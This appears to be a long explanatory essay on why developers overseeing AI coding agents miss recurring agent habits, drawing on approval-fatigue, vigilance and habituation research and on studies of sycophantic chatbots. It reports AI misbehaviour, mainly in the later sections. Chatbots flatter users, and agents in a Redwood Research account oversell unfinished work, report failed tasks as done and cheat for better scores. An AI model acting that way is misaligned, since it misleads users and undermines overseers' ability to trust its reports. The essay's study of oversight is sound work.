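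The evidence is thin, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. Only six people contributed to the group of 11 tasks. If each task counts as an independent trial, 1 success in 11 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 41%. The paper also reports a 40% success rate for all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 successes, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the group of 11, it would double that group's rate but wouldn't remove the gap between the groups.

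The two groups also faced different sets of tasks, some far harder than others. The researchers still found a difference after correcting for each task's average success rate, but only Equipment and Waitlist appeared in both groups. When a correct task came between, the silent defect was always the last task of its round, so tiredness or impatience could also have contributed.

Overall, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before the visible failure in a round (39%) as after it (40%). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, after everyone had met a visible failure in the first. It neither confirms nor rules out that people are more careful for a short time after a visible failure.

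### From single defects to recurring habits

Some differences between the laboratory and ordinary work made errors easier to catch, and others made them harder. Four of every six tasks began with defective code, a far higher rate than most developers meet, and participants knew that researchers were recording them, which should have made them more suspicious. But they had no stake in the product, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. They also worked on single functions in unfamiliar code. A developer who has maintained her billing software for years would probably think of refunds without prompting, but she would have to look for the error in a much larger change.

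The study provides even less evidence about recurring patterns. Each task had one defect, which participants could find by comparing the code with the written requirements. Those requirements don't cover habits such as how many files the agent opens before an edit.

Two of the six defects resemble each other. In both Equipment and Waitlist, the code keeps the first record in the list and ignores the times in the records. The two tasks belonged to different sets, so a participant could have met one defect in each round. The researchers scored the tasks separately, and the closing interview asked about confidence and checking, so the published results don't show whether anyone who met both defects noticed that the agent had made the same mistake twice.

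## How scrutiny falls over repeated approvals

The programmers in that experiment judged six pieces of finished code. A developer at work also makes a long series of smaller decisions, because the agent asks for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. The developer with the billing software answers about twenty of these prompts a day, or about five thousand in a working year.

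A user could notice an agent's habit in its approval prompts, such as skipping the project's checks, if she is still reading the prompts when the habit has recurred often enough to recognise.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

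Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which can replace the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The low starting rate of rejection matters as much as the decline. About 83% of testers who saw the command early approved it, so fatigue from a long session can't explain most of the failure.

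The decline is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. People who approve prompts quickly also get through more of them, so the late group may have included more careless testers from the start. Randomizing the position within each session would only partly fix this, because only long sessions have a fiftieth prompt. The late group was also fairly small. If no group refused the command more than 17% of the time, the overall rate of 13.6% means that the late group contained at most about 28% of the testers, or some 300 people, of whom at most about 15 refused.

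The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where nothing valuable could break, so some may have read the command, seen that it was dangerous and approved it anyway. The vendor's records wouldn't distinguish them from people who never read it. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them should be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had a reason to want a low number, because it published the study to justify making its automated check the default, and that case is stronger if people review badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already blamed "approval fatigue". Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, before the results appeared, that the main risks were far lower with the automated check than with an average human reviewer. That motive doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but a developer guarding her own company's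 invoices may well do better than 13.6%.

According to Anthropic, scrutiny falls because reviewing becomes a habit. Older research describes several ways people stop noticing things, and some fit permission prompts better than others.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. In his results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

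Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Mackworth could reduce or remove it by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how they were doing, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then. Urging them to pay attention had no effect.

A person who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them apart from everything else, or may have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It treats each event as producing some amount of evidence, and assumes that the observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is

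$$d' = \frac{\mu_{s} - \mu_{n}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_n$ are the average evidence from signals and non-signals, and $\sigma$ is the spread around each average. If $d'$ falls, the two have become harder to tell apart. If the threshold rises, the observer reports fewer real signals but also raises fewer false alarms. Researchers have argued since 1963 about how much each contributes, and some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may come from moments when people simply weren't attending. Many studies do find a rising threshold. One explanation, which a 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported, is that people begin by overestimating how common the signals are and report fewer as they learn the true rate.

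Something similar could happen to a tester who starts out wary and then approves thirty harmless commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so its figures can't show whether the testers had stopped seeing the danger or become less willing to refuse.

Mackworth's signals were also brief, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The vigilance decrement probably better describes a person watching an agent's trace scroll past than one answering prompts. It also develops over minutes, but Anthropic counted prompts, and fifty prompts could take a quarter of an hour or a whole afternoon.

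### Dangers that seldom appear

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

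This effect can occur without a long watch, and even when the signal stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays in view until the person chooses to move on. The same is true of a permission prompt. One possible reason for the misses is that people who rarely find anything answer too fast. Letting them correct their last answer removed the effect in some experiments, but not in searches of realistic X-ray images of luggage. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the displays and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

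The effect also occurs in people who search for a living. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed during normal screening, according to the trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

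Dangerous commands are about as rare as cancers in screening. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, and 0.3% of tool calls in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data looked irreversible. Many of those calls must have been deletions the user wanted, so the truly dangerous share was probably lower.

The rarity of dangerous commands could explain why testers did badly from the start, if they had used coding agents before and learned to expect harmless prompts. But people in the search experiments still found 70% of the rarest targets, whereas the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison, the size of the gap suggests that many testers weren't searching the prompts for danger at all.

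### Warnings that always look the same

Habituation, a decreased response to something a person has met repeatedly, can happen very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports a large drop in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time people saw a security warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while showing them the same warnings several times a day. They mixed in new pictures of ordinary software, which helped separate habituation from tiredness. The average number of eye fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

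In their second experiment, 102 students used their own phones for three weeks to download and rate three apps each weekday from an online store the researchers had built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules first. They rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% by the end.

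Neither long monitoring sessions nor the rarity of forbidden permissions can easily explain this decline, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day and over a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. Among students randomly assigned warnings that always looked the same, the rate fell from 87% to 55%. Among those assigned warnings that kept changing in appearance, it fell only to 76%. The unchanging appearance therefore caused part of the decline. The smaller decline in the second group may have a different cause, such as students learning that nothing bad happened after they installed a forbidden app.

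Vance and colleagues explain habituation as an unconscious process in which the brain builds a model of a warning, compares each new warning with it and responds less when they match. A permission prompt has the same layout every time, so it can match the model even if the command inside it is new. Vance and colleagues also cite an earlier online experiment in which only 14% of people noticed at once that the message in a repeated dialog box had changed. That experiment is the closest of this older research to Anthropic's swapped prompt, although the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

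### Trust in a system that usually works

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

Complacency affects people who have other tasks to do, unlike the vigilance decrement, which affects people who only have to watch. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) made monitoring an automated system the only task, people detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Complacency also doesn't depend on warnings that look alike, and it can occur when failures are fairly common. In another experiment, people who had other tasks monitored poorly when the automation worked 87.5% of the time throughout. They did better when its reliability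 alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Placing the automated task in the centre of the display didn't prevent complacency, so people weren't missing failures just because they were looking elsewhere.

A developer who answers email while her agent works is in much the same position as the people in these experiments. Anthropic's testers were too, to some extent, because each prompt interrupted the coding they thought they were there to do. Complacency and rarity could both help explain the low refusal rate at the start of the sessions. Habituation and falling expectations better explain why the rate fell further as the number of prompts grew, if the decline is real.

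### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic also reports that, in their own work, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reviewing them.

The 97% approval rate can't show this by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous command and a user who refuses none would differ in their approval rates by only a tenth of a percentage point.

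The difference between prompts and plans is more informative. It shows that people don't simply accept whatever the agent puts in front of them. But it has several possible explanations besides inattention:

- A plan may be wrong more often than a command. If the developer corrects it at the start, most of the commands that follow will be ones she wants.
- Rejecting a plan may be a normal part of discussing it. She might agree with four of the five steps and reject the plan to change the other one.
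- A plan concerns what she wants, which she knows. A prompt may ask whether a long shell command is safe, which she may not be able to judge.
- A plan usually arrives when she has just given the instruction and is still thinking about it. A prompt can arrive twenty minutes later, in the middle of something else.

The users who see plans may also differ from those who answer most of the prompts. The averages also combine beginners with experienced users, who may approve differently.

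Comparing the 3% refusal rate with the tester study makes inattention more plausible. Testers who were shown the plainly dangerous command late refused it about 5% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary users refuse commands in general. These are different people in different circumstances, but the result is roughly what we would expect if most of the late group had stopped reading the text.

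Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything that ran through a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command. At some point, 62% of users had turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

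These settings make the 97% harder to interpret. The people who still see every prompt may be more cautious than average, and the commands that still trigger prompts may be less routine. If so, users would probably approve an even larger share of the commands that no longer trigger one. A user who chooses "Don't ask again" at one prompt also approves every later command it covers, including those that might have revealed a pattern in the agent's behaviour.

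### How repetition makes a habit look normal

Suppose the billing developer's agent often saves its changes with an option that skips the checks her project runs beforehand. The option appears at the end of the command in the permission prompt. The first time, she notices it and wonders why it is there. One of the checks is broken that morning, so skipping them seems reasonable, and she approves. The next day she sees the option again and remembers that it was fine. By the second week, the broken check has been working again for days, but she recognises the general shape of the command and approves it without reading to the end.

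She read the prompts when she had too few cases to recognise a habit, and stopped reading as the cases accumulated. Her first approval also made the later ones easier. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answers to new ones, even when the risk had changed.

A decline in attention could make her less likely to notice that the option recurs. As a rough estimate, suppose the option appears in ten prompts, and she notices it at the rates at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, 17% for the first five prompts and 5% for the last five. Her chance of noticing it at least twice would be about 30%, compared with about 53% if the rate had stayed at 17%. Both figures are probably too high, because an option at the end of a routine command is less noticeable than a plainly dangerous command.

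Habituation makes an agent's habits especially hard to notice. Each repetition of a command strengthens the developer's memory of it, so the next one looks familiar and is less likely to attract her attention than an unusual command. After a few weeks, she might be more surprised if the option were missing. This is an inference from how people respond to repeated warnings, as no experiment here tested whether they notice an agent's habits in this way.

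It also suggests that habits that start late are especially easy to miss. A model update could make the agent start skipping the checks in the third month, when the developer has already approved more than a thousand prompts. She would never have read this command as carefully as she read the prompts in her first week. A break or an obvious failure might restore her attention, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the extra care after a failure seemed to fade quickly.

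Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so many developers now see few or no permission prompts. Anthropic designed the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It would normally let an agent edit files after reading too little, however often the agent did so.

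## Why a recurring habit is harder to notice than a single mistake

If the billing developer's agent has a habit of reading too little before it edits, she will have to notice it herself. Skimming reduces her chance of recognising a habit more than her chance of catching a single mistake, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### A simple model of noticing

Suppose the agent gives $n$ responses and its habit appears in a share $q$ of them. In each of those responses, the developer reads the passage that shows the habit with probability $r$. If she reads it, she notices that it is odd with probability $d$. She recognises the pattern once she has noticed $k$ cases.

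Each response then gives her a registered case with probability $p = qrd$. If the responses are independent, the number of cases she registers, $X$, follows a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Her chance of recognising the pattern is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The following figures are assumed for illustration, not measured. An agent gives 100 responses over about eleven days, at nine jobs a day. The habit appears in 5% of them, and the developer notices half of the cases she reads. If she reads every response, the chance $p$ that a given response shows the habit and she notices it is $0.05 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, so she notices 2.5 cases on average. If she reads a fifth of the responses, $p$ is 0.005, and she notices half a case on average.

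| Share of the output she reads | At least one case | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | 72% | 46% |
| Half | 72% | 36% | 13% |
| A fifth | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| A tenth | 22% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

Suppose a reader needs to notice three cases before she recognises a habit, because one or two could be coincidence. Reading a fifth of the output instead of all of it cuts her chance of recognising it from 46% to 1.4%, a factor of more than thirty. Her chance of noticing at least one case falls only from 92% to 39%.

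If a mistake is just as odd as the habit but appears in only one response, the reader catches it with probability $rd$, which is 50% if she reads everything and 10% if she reads a fifth. Someone who reads everything is therefore about as likely to recognise the habit as to catch the mistake, while someone who reads a fifth is seven times as likely to catch the mistake.

The chance of recognising the habit falls so fast because she has to read every one of the three cases. When registered cases are rare, nearly all of the probability comes from registering exactly $k$ of them, and the formula is close to

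$$P(X \ge k) \approx \binom{n}{k} (qd)^k\, r^k$$

When registered cases are rare, halving her reading halves her chance of registering one case but divides her chance of registering three by eight. Across the last two rows of the table, the chance of registering three falls about sevenfold. The drop is smaller near the top of the table, where registered cases aren't rare.

She could also make up for skimming by waiting. After 500 responses, someone who reads a fifth of them has the same 46% chance as someone who reads all of the first 100. At ten minutes per response, both spend about 17 hours reading, but the skimmer takes eleven weeks instead of eleven days. This only works if she still remembers a case from the first week when she sees another in the eleventh.

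Skimming hides occasional habits, such as an agent skipping the tests in one job out of twenty, much more than common ones. If the habit appeared in half of the responses instead of 5%, someone who read a fifth of the output would have an 88% chance of noticing three cases in 100 responses.

### Where the assumptions fail

People don't pick passages at random. If the developer always reads the closing message and never opens the trace, $r$ is close to 1 for habits of wording in that message and close to 0 for habits in how the agent searches and edits. Her chance of recognising a habit is then 46% if it is in the wording and zero if it is in the searching or editing, however long she waits. A fixed routine can still catch more habits overall. If a fifth of the agent's habits show up in the closing message, she recognises about 9% of all its habits by reading only that message, compared with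 1.4% if she reads a random fifth of everything.

Tang and colleagues found that trouble in one session made trouble in the next more likely. Cases of a habit may cluster in the same way around one part of a project. A developer could then meet three cases in two days if she reads closely, but she may miss all of them if she is busy that week.

A reader's chance of registering a case can also change as she reads. Suppose the first case she registers puts her on the alert, so that she registers every case she reads from then on. The thorough reader's chance of registering three cases rises from 46% to 73%, and the skimmer's from 1.4% to 4.5%. The skimmer's chance more than triples but stays low, because she probably won't register the first case and can't register cases she doesn't read. Getting used to the habit would instead lower a reader's chance of registering later cases.

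The assumed 50% may be far too high for many habits. A one-file edit looks normal, so she might notice only one in ten. Then $p$ is again 0.005, and she has a 1.4% chance of recognising the habit even if she reads every word.

In the model, she also never forgets a case. If she recalls only half of the cases she registered, the effect is the same as halving her reading. The thorough reader's chance drops from 46% to 13%, and the skimmer's from 1.4% to 0.2%.

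### Remembering how often something happened

That may be too pessimistic, because people seem to be unusually good at remembering frequencies. The psychologists Lynn Hasher and Rose Zacks argued in 1979 that people automatically record how often things happen. As Winkler, Glauer and colleagues (2015) summarise the claim in *The Impact of Attention on Judgments of Frequency and Duration*, people can estimate frequencies accurately without deliberately counting, even under stress or while doing something else. According to *Attention, memory and consciousness*, frequency judgments were fairly similar in children, younger and older adults, and people with depression, while free recall varied between these groups.

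If this applied to agents, the developer could have a decent sense of how often her agent skips the project's checks without keeping a tally. But her estimate would leave out any cases in passages she didn't read.

Judging frequency also depends on attention more than the word "automatic" implies. Winkler and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged frequencies more accurately after processing the items more deeply. In one, the condition that demanded the most attention produced the most accurate estimates. In another, people became less sensitive to frequency when they had a second task. The developer nearly always has a second task too, because she delegated work to the agent to free up time for it.

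Winkler and colleagues' own experiment points to another source of error. They showed 75 students first names or pictures, each of which appeared two, four or eight times, for a total of 16, 24 or 32 seconds. While some were on the screen, the students had to hold up a dumbbell, which forced them to keep watching until the name or picture disappeared. Afterwards they estimated how often and for how long they had seen each one. Time on screen had a large effect on estimates of frequency, but only for pictures that students had watched while lifting the dumbbell. So paying close attention can let duration distort people's sense of how often something happened. If the same is true of agents, one failure that took an hour to sort out might weigh more in the developer's memory than several that took seconds.

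The items in such experiments are also much easier to count than an agent's habits. A first name is identical each time it appears, whereas edits made after too little reading can each involve a different file, bug and closing message. The developer has to recognise these edits as the same habit before she can count them. Some habits are omissions, such as not opening a file, and may leave nothing on the screen to count.

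The students also knew which names to judge because the researchers asked about each one, but nobody asks the developer how often her agent has skipped the checks. People can even respond to a pattern without being aware of it. *Are there multiple ways to direct attention in working memory?* cites evidence that patients with amnesia get better at a movement task when a pattern recurs, even though they don't notice the pattern. Similarly, the developer might start adding "read the whole module first" to her instructions without concluding that the agent reads too little, so she couldn't report the habit to anyone.

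Even an accurate count of such edits wouldn't settle whether there is a pattern, because some of the jobs may not have needed more reading.

### Seeing a habit that isn't there

A user who notices a habit may also be wrong about it. In the frequency illusion, something seems to have become common when a person has only just started to notice it, as often happens with a newly learned word.

The model shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose the developer reads everything, and the agent praises her question in 5% of its responses. At first she notices half of these cases, or 2.5 in every 100 responses. Then a colleague complains about the praise, and she starts to notice all of them, or 5 in every 100. To her, the habit seems to have doubled, although the agent hasn't changed. If the complaint came in the same week as a model update, she would probably blame the update.

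She might also be right to blame it. Anthropic confirmed a fault behind some of the early 2026 complaints that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. But she can't tell from memory whether the agent has changed or she has only just noticed the habit, because she has no record of the cases she missed earlier.

Skimming hides real habits, but it also makes a reader less likely to see a habit that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent has no habit, but she misreads 2% of its responses as showing one. If she reads all 100 responses, she has a 32% chance of collecting three false cases and seeing a pattern. If she reads a fifth of them, the chance is only 0.8%.

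A developer who knows she skims might try to compensate by treating a single odd case as a sign of a habit. If she reads a fifth of the output and misreads at the same rate, she would then see a pattern 59% of the time when the habit exists and 33% of the time when it doesn't. Her suspicion would be a reason to look further, but weak evidence of a habit by itself.

### Skewed pictures in plain view

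The developer might miss a habit because she didn't read the relevant passages, forgot them, or never compared them. An experiment can separate these explanations by showing people the passages and asking about them straight away.

For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar built 12 versions of a prototype system that classified facial expressions, and showed people some of the pictures that had supposedly trained it. In some versions the happy faces were white and the unhappy ones Black, while in others all the faces were white. The researchers then asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. They ran three experiments with 769 participants in total, and Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants in all three noticed no bias. Sundar was surprised that they missed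 the link between race and emotion even when it was obvious.

These people didn't have to remember anything for weeks or search a log. They apparently looked at the faces one by one, or as a set of happy and sad faces, without comparing the groups by race. A developer reading ten self-reports in a row could similarly check whether each describes a finished job without comparing how they describe it.

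The question about equal treatment may exaggerate the failure somewhat. A person could notice that all the happy faces were white and still answer that the system treated everyone equally, if they assumed the software would handle the imbalance.

Participants were much more likely to perceive bias when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's emotions while classifying white people's correctly. Chen says that people who see such biased performance ignore the training data and judge by the outcome. The developer similarly judges her agent by whether the invoices come out right. That works if the agent's habit causes visible failures, but a habit of reading too little may cause none for months.

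In the third experiment, which included equal numbers of Black and white participants, the Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People may therefore notice a bias more easily when it goes against them.

### A writing assistant with an opinion

An older experiment with writing assistants fits that explanation. Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had 1,000 people write with a language model whose suggestions favoured one side of an argument, then asked them whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. About 30% of those who disagreed with the model noticed the skew, a higher share than among those who agreed with it. But more than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced.

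The researchers also asked participants whether the model had affected what they wrote. About 34% of those who shared its opinion thought it had, compared with about 20% of those who didn't, even though the second group was better at noticing the slant. Noticing a habit seems to be separate from recognising its effect on one's own work.

The language models of 2023 were far weaker than current agents, and the sentences they suggested were much shorter than an agent's self-report. But the writers had to decide whether to accept each suggestion, so they probably read the slanted text more closely than most developers read an agent's trace.

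### Chatbots that agree too much

If people are worse at noticing a slant in their own favour, flattery should be especially hard to detect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single answer reveals little about whether the AI is flattering the user. When someone asks whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, usually no fact would show the answer to be wrong, and they may really have been in the right.

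A model's tendency to side with the user shows only across many answers. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. A person who received one such verdict would have no way of knowing how often the model gave the same verdict to others.

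In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, in eight rounds of messages. Half of the chatbots had instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified. People who talked to these chatbots rated the quality of the responses 9% higher than the others did, and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right.

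In written comments afterwards, some people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. These comments are limited evidence because they don't show what people who never mentioned objectivity thought. The other chatbot was also slanted, since it was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People mentioned objectivity about equally often for both chatbots, even though each one's verdict was fixed before the conversation began. This suggests that they couldn't identify a fixed slant in either direction from one conversation.

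A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers by asking a chatbot for examples. The rule was that the numbers were even. If someone guessed that each number must be two more than the last, a chatbot that picks examples to suit this guess might offer 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14. Both sets fit the real rule, so neither is a mistake, but together they make the wrong guess seem more likely.

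A chatbot with no special instructions behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses. The 105 people who used it grew more confident between the first and third rounds. People who instead received random examples of even numbers found the rule nearly five times as often. The researchers argue that even a perfectly rational person would become overconfident if they assumed the chatbot's examples were a fair sample. The user would have to ask how the chatbot had chosen its examples, which they can't tell from any single one.

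More exposure to the same chatbot doesn't necessarily help people notice its habits. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 200 people one of four versions of a chatbot and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be extremely agreeable. The fourth had no such instructions.

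People clearly reacted to the accurate version, rating it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the extremely agreeable one. But they didn't rate either agreeable version significantly differently from the ordinary chatbot on respect, satisfaction or trust. These versions behaved very differently in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing them to accept wrong answers. The ordinary chatbot ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, and the extremely agreeable one 8.7% of the time.

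Naveed and Fain asked for ratings, not whether people had noticed anything, so someone could have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so the chatbot's worst tendency, abandoning correct answers, would have been hard to see. The ordinary chatbot already agreed with users' stated views in 72 to 80% of cases in the tests of agreement, so people may have been used to it. With about 50 people per version, the study could also easily have missed a small difference. Still, the results suggest that a user's satisfaction with an agent is a poor guide to how strongly it is biased in their favour.

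### A planted habit that most people missed

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. In the study, 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning were asked to improve two programs, each with four planted errors. They had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots had the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one had instructions to go along with them.

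With the less agreeable chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in a program, but with the agreeable one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

In the final interview, the researchers asked whether the students had noticed any differences between the two chatbots. Seven of the 24 described something related to excessive agreement, such as a lack of alternative ideas. Five mentioned another difference, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve had noticed nothing. The paper's figure of 71% who missed the sycophancy combines the last two groups. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but gave the less agreeable one higher marks for helping them consider alternatives, so they had picked up on some of the difference even if they couldn't name it.

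An outside annotator who compared the chatbots' answers directly found the difference much easier to see than the students did. On a sample of questions that contained misconceptions, the annotator judged the agreeable chatbot more validating 77% of the time and the other chatbot more validating 3% of the time. The annotator knew what to look for and saw both answers to each question, whereas the students saw one answer at a time and had a program to fix.

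Several students noticed a difference between the two chatbots but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. But the students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates. These students had noticed and compared the behaviour correctly, and failed only to attribute it to the chatbot.

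Knowing about sycophancy doesn't seem to have made students much better at noticing it. When the interviewer raised the subject, at least twelve students described chatbots in their own lives that gave inconsistent answers to agree with them. Only four of those twelve had noticed excessive agreement in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. The numbers are too small to rule out some benefit, but it seems a person can know about a habit in general and still miss it while working.

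Half of the students in the same interviews seem to have learned from everyday use that chatbots agree too readily, which suggests that people do eventually recognise some habits. They may have had help, because the press and other users discussed sycophancy widely in 2025, and the interviewer asked about it by name. An agent's habit of opening too few files has had no such publicity.

Bo and colleagues studied a chatbot that answered questions, not an agent that worked by itself. None of the researchers described here planted a recurring habit in a coding agent and later asked its regular users whether they had noticed it, so the claim that such habits are hard to notice in agents rests on inference. Regular users see far more of an agent than these students saw of a chatbot in 15 minutes, which should make its habits easier to notice. But they also leave much of its output unread, spread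 their reading over weeks, and seldom get to compare it with a second agent doing the same job.

### One heavy user's account

Some people who work with agents all day do recognise their habits. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a researcher describes how this happened while working mainly with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher believes that these agents tend to oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. The researcher often felt that the work was making good progress, only to find out later that it had gone much less well.

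In one case, the researcher asked an agent to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while it waits for another. The agent wrote new asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its self-report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The researcher found the problem only when a quick check showed that the program didn't work. It then took several more prompts to get the agent to finish the job.

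In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. The researcher discovered the failure when they tried to use the machines, and the agent acknowledged it as soon as they asked.

In the example most relevant to skimming, several agents worked on the same problem in parallel, and one got a much better score by cheating. The researcher asked another agent to describe the approaches and merge them, then lost time refining the result before realising that cheating was involved. A close reader could have identified the cheating from the description, but nothing in it drew attention to the problem.

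Each of these incidents could pass for an isolated mistake. The researcher saw a pattern because they had many cases and kept running into the same behaviour while trying to prevent it. They told the agent to be thorough and gave it a checklist to complete before stopping, but it still found excuses to stop early. They also noticed that the agents tended to skip parts of a task that were difficult and hard to check for completion. Hardly anyone could have learned that from a single self-report, because it requires comparing the skipped and completed parts of many tasks.

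The account includes few counts, and the researcher's work involves looking for this kind of behaviour, so the frequency illusion could have inflated some of the impressions. The researcher also admits that it's often unclear whether an agent was making its work look better than it was or wasn't capable of doing it properly. Those are different patterns, although they affect the user in similar ways.

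The researcher also warns that their experience isn't typical. They often gave agents very hard tasks with results that were difficult to check, and let them run for a long time without supervision. On some of these tasks, the agents cheated well over half the time. At that rate, even someone who skims is likely to come across several cases. The researcher expects the same problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. If so, any one response the billing developer reads is less likely to contain the problem, but she would need to see far more responses before she could recognise the habit.

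## What expertise changes

The researcher at Redwood Research who recognised several of Claude's habits had the advantage of understanding the technical work, using agents all day, and looking for this kind of behaviour as part of the job. The billing developer knows her invoices better than anyone, but she has used a coding agent for only a few months and has never studied how language models behave.

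Different kinds of expertise help with different things. People who know the subject find more mistakes. Experienced agent users supervise agents differently, but there is little evidence that practice alone makes them better at finding mistakes. People who know how AI models usually write can be very good at recognising patterns, at least in wording.

### Knowing the subject

In the experiment in which programmers checked an agent's code for hidden defects, the better programmers found more of them. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their own Python skills, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose with the rating:

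| Self-rated level | What this level meant | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Can read and write simple scripts | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | Comfortable with functions, data structures and common libraries | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | Comfortable writing complex programs | 7 | 57.1% |

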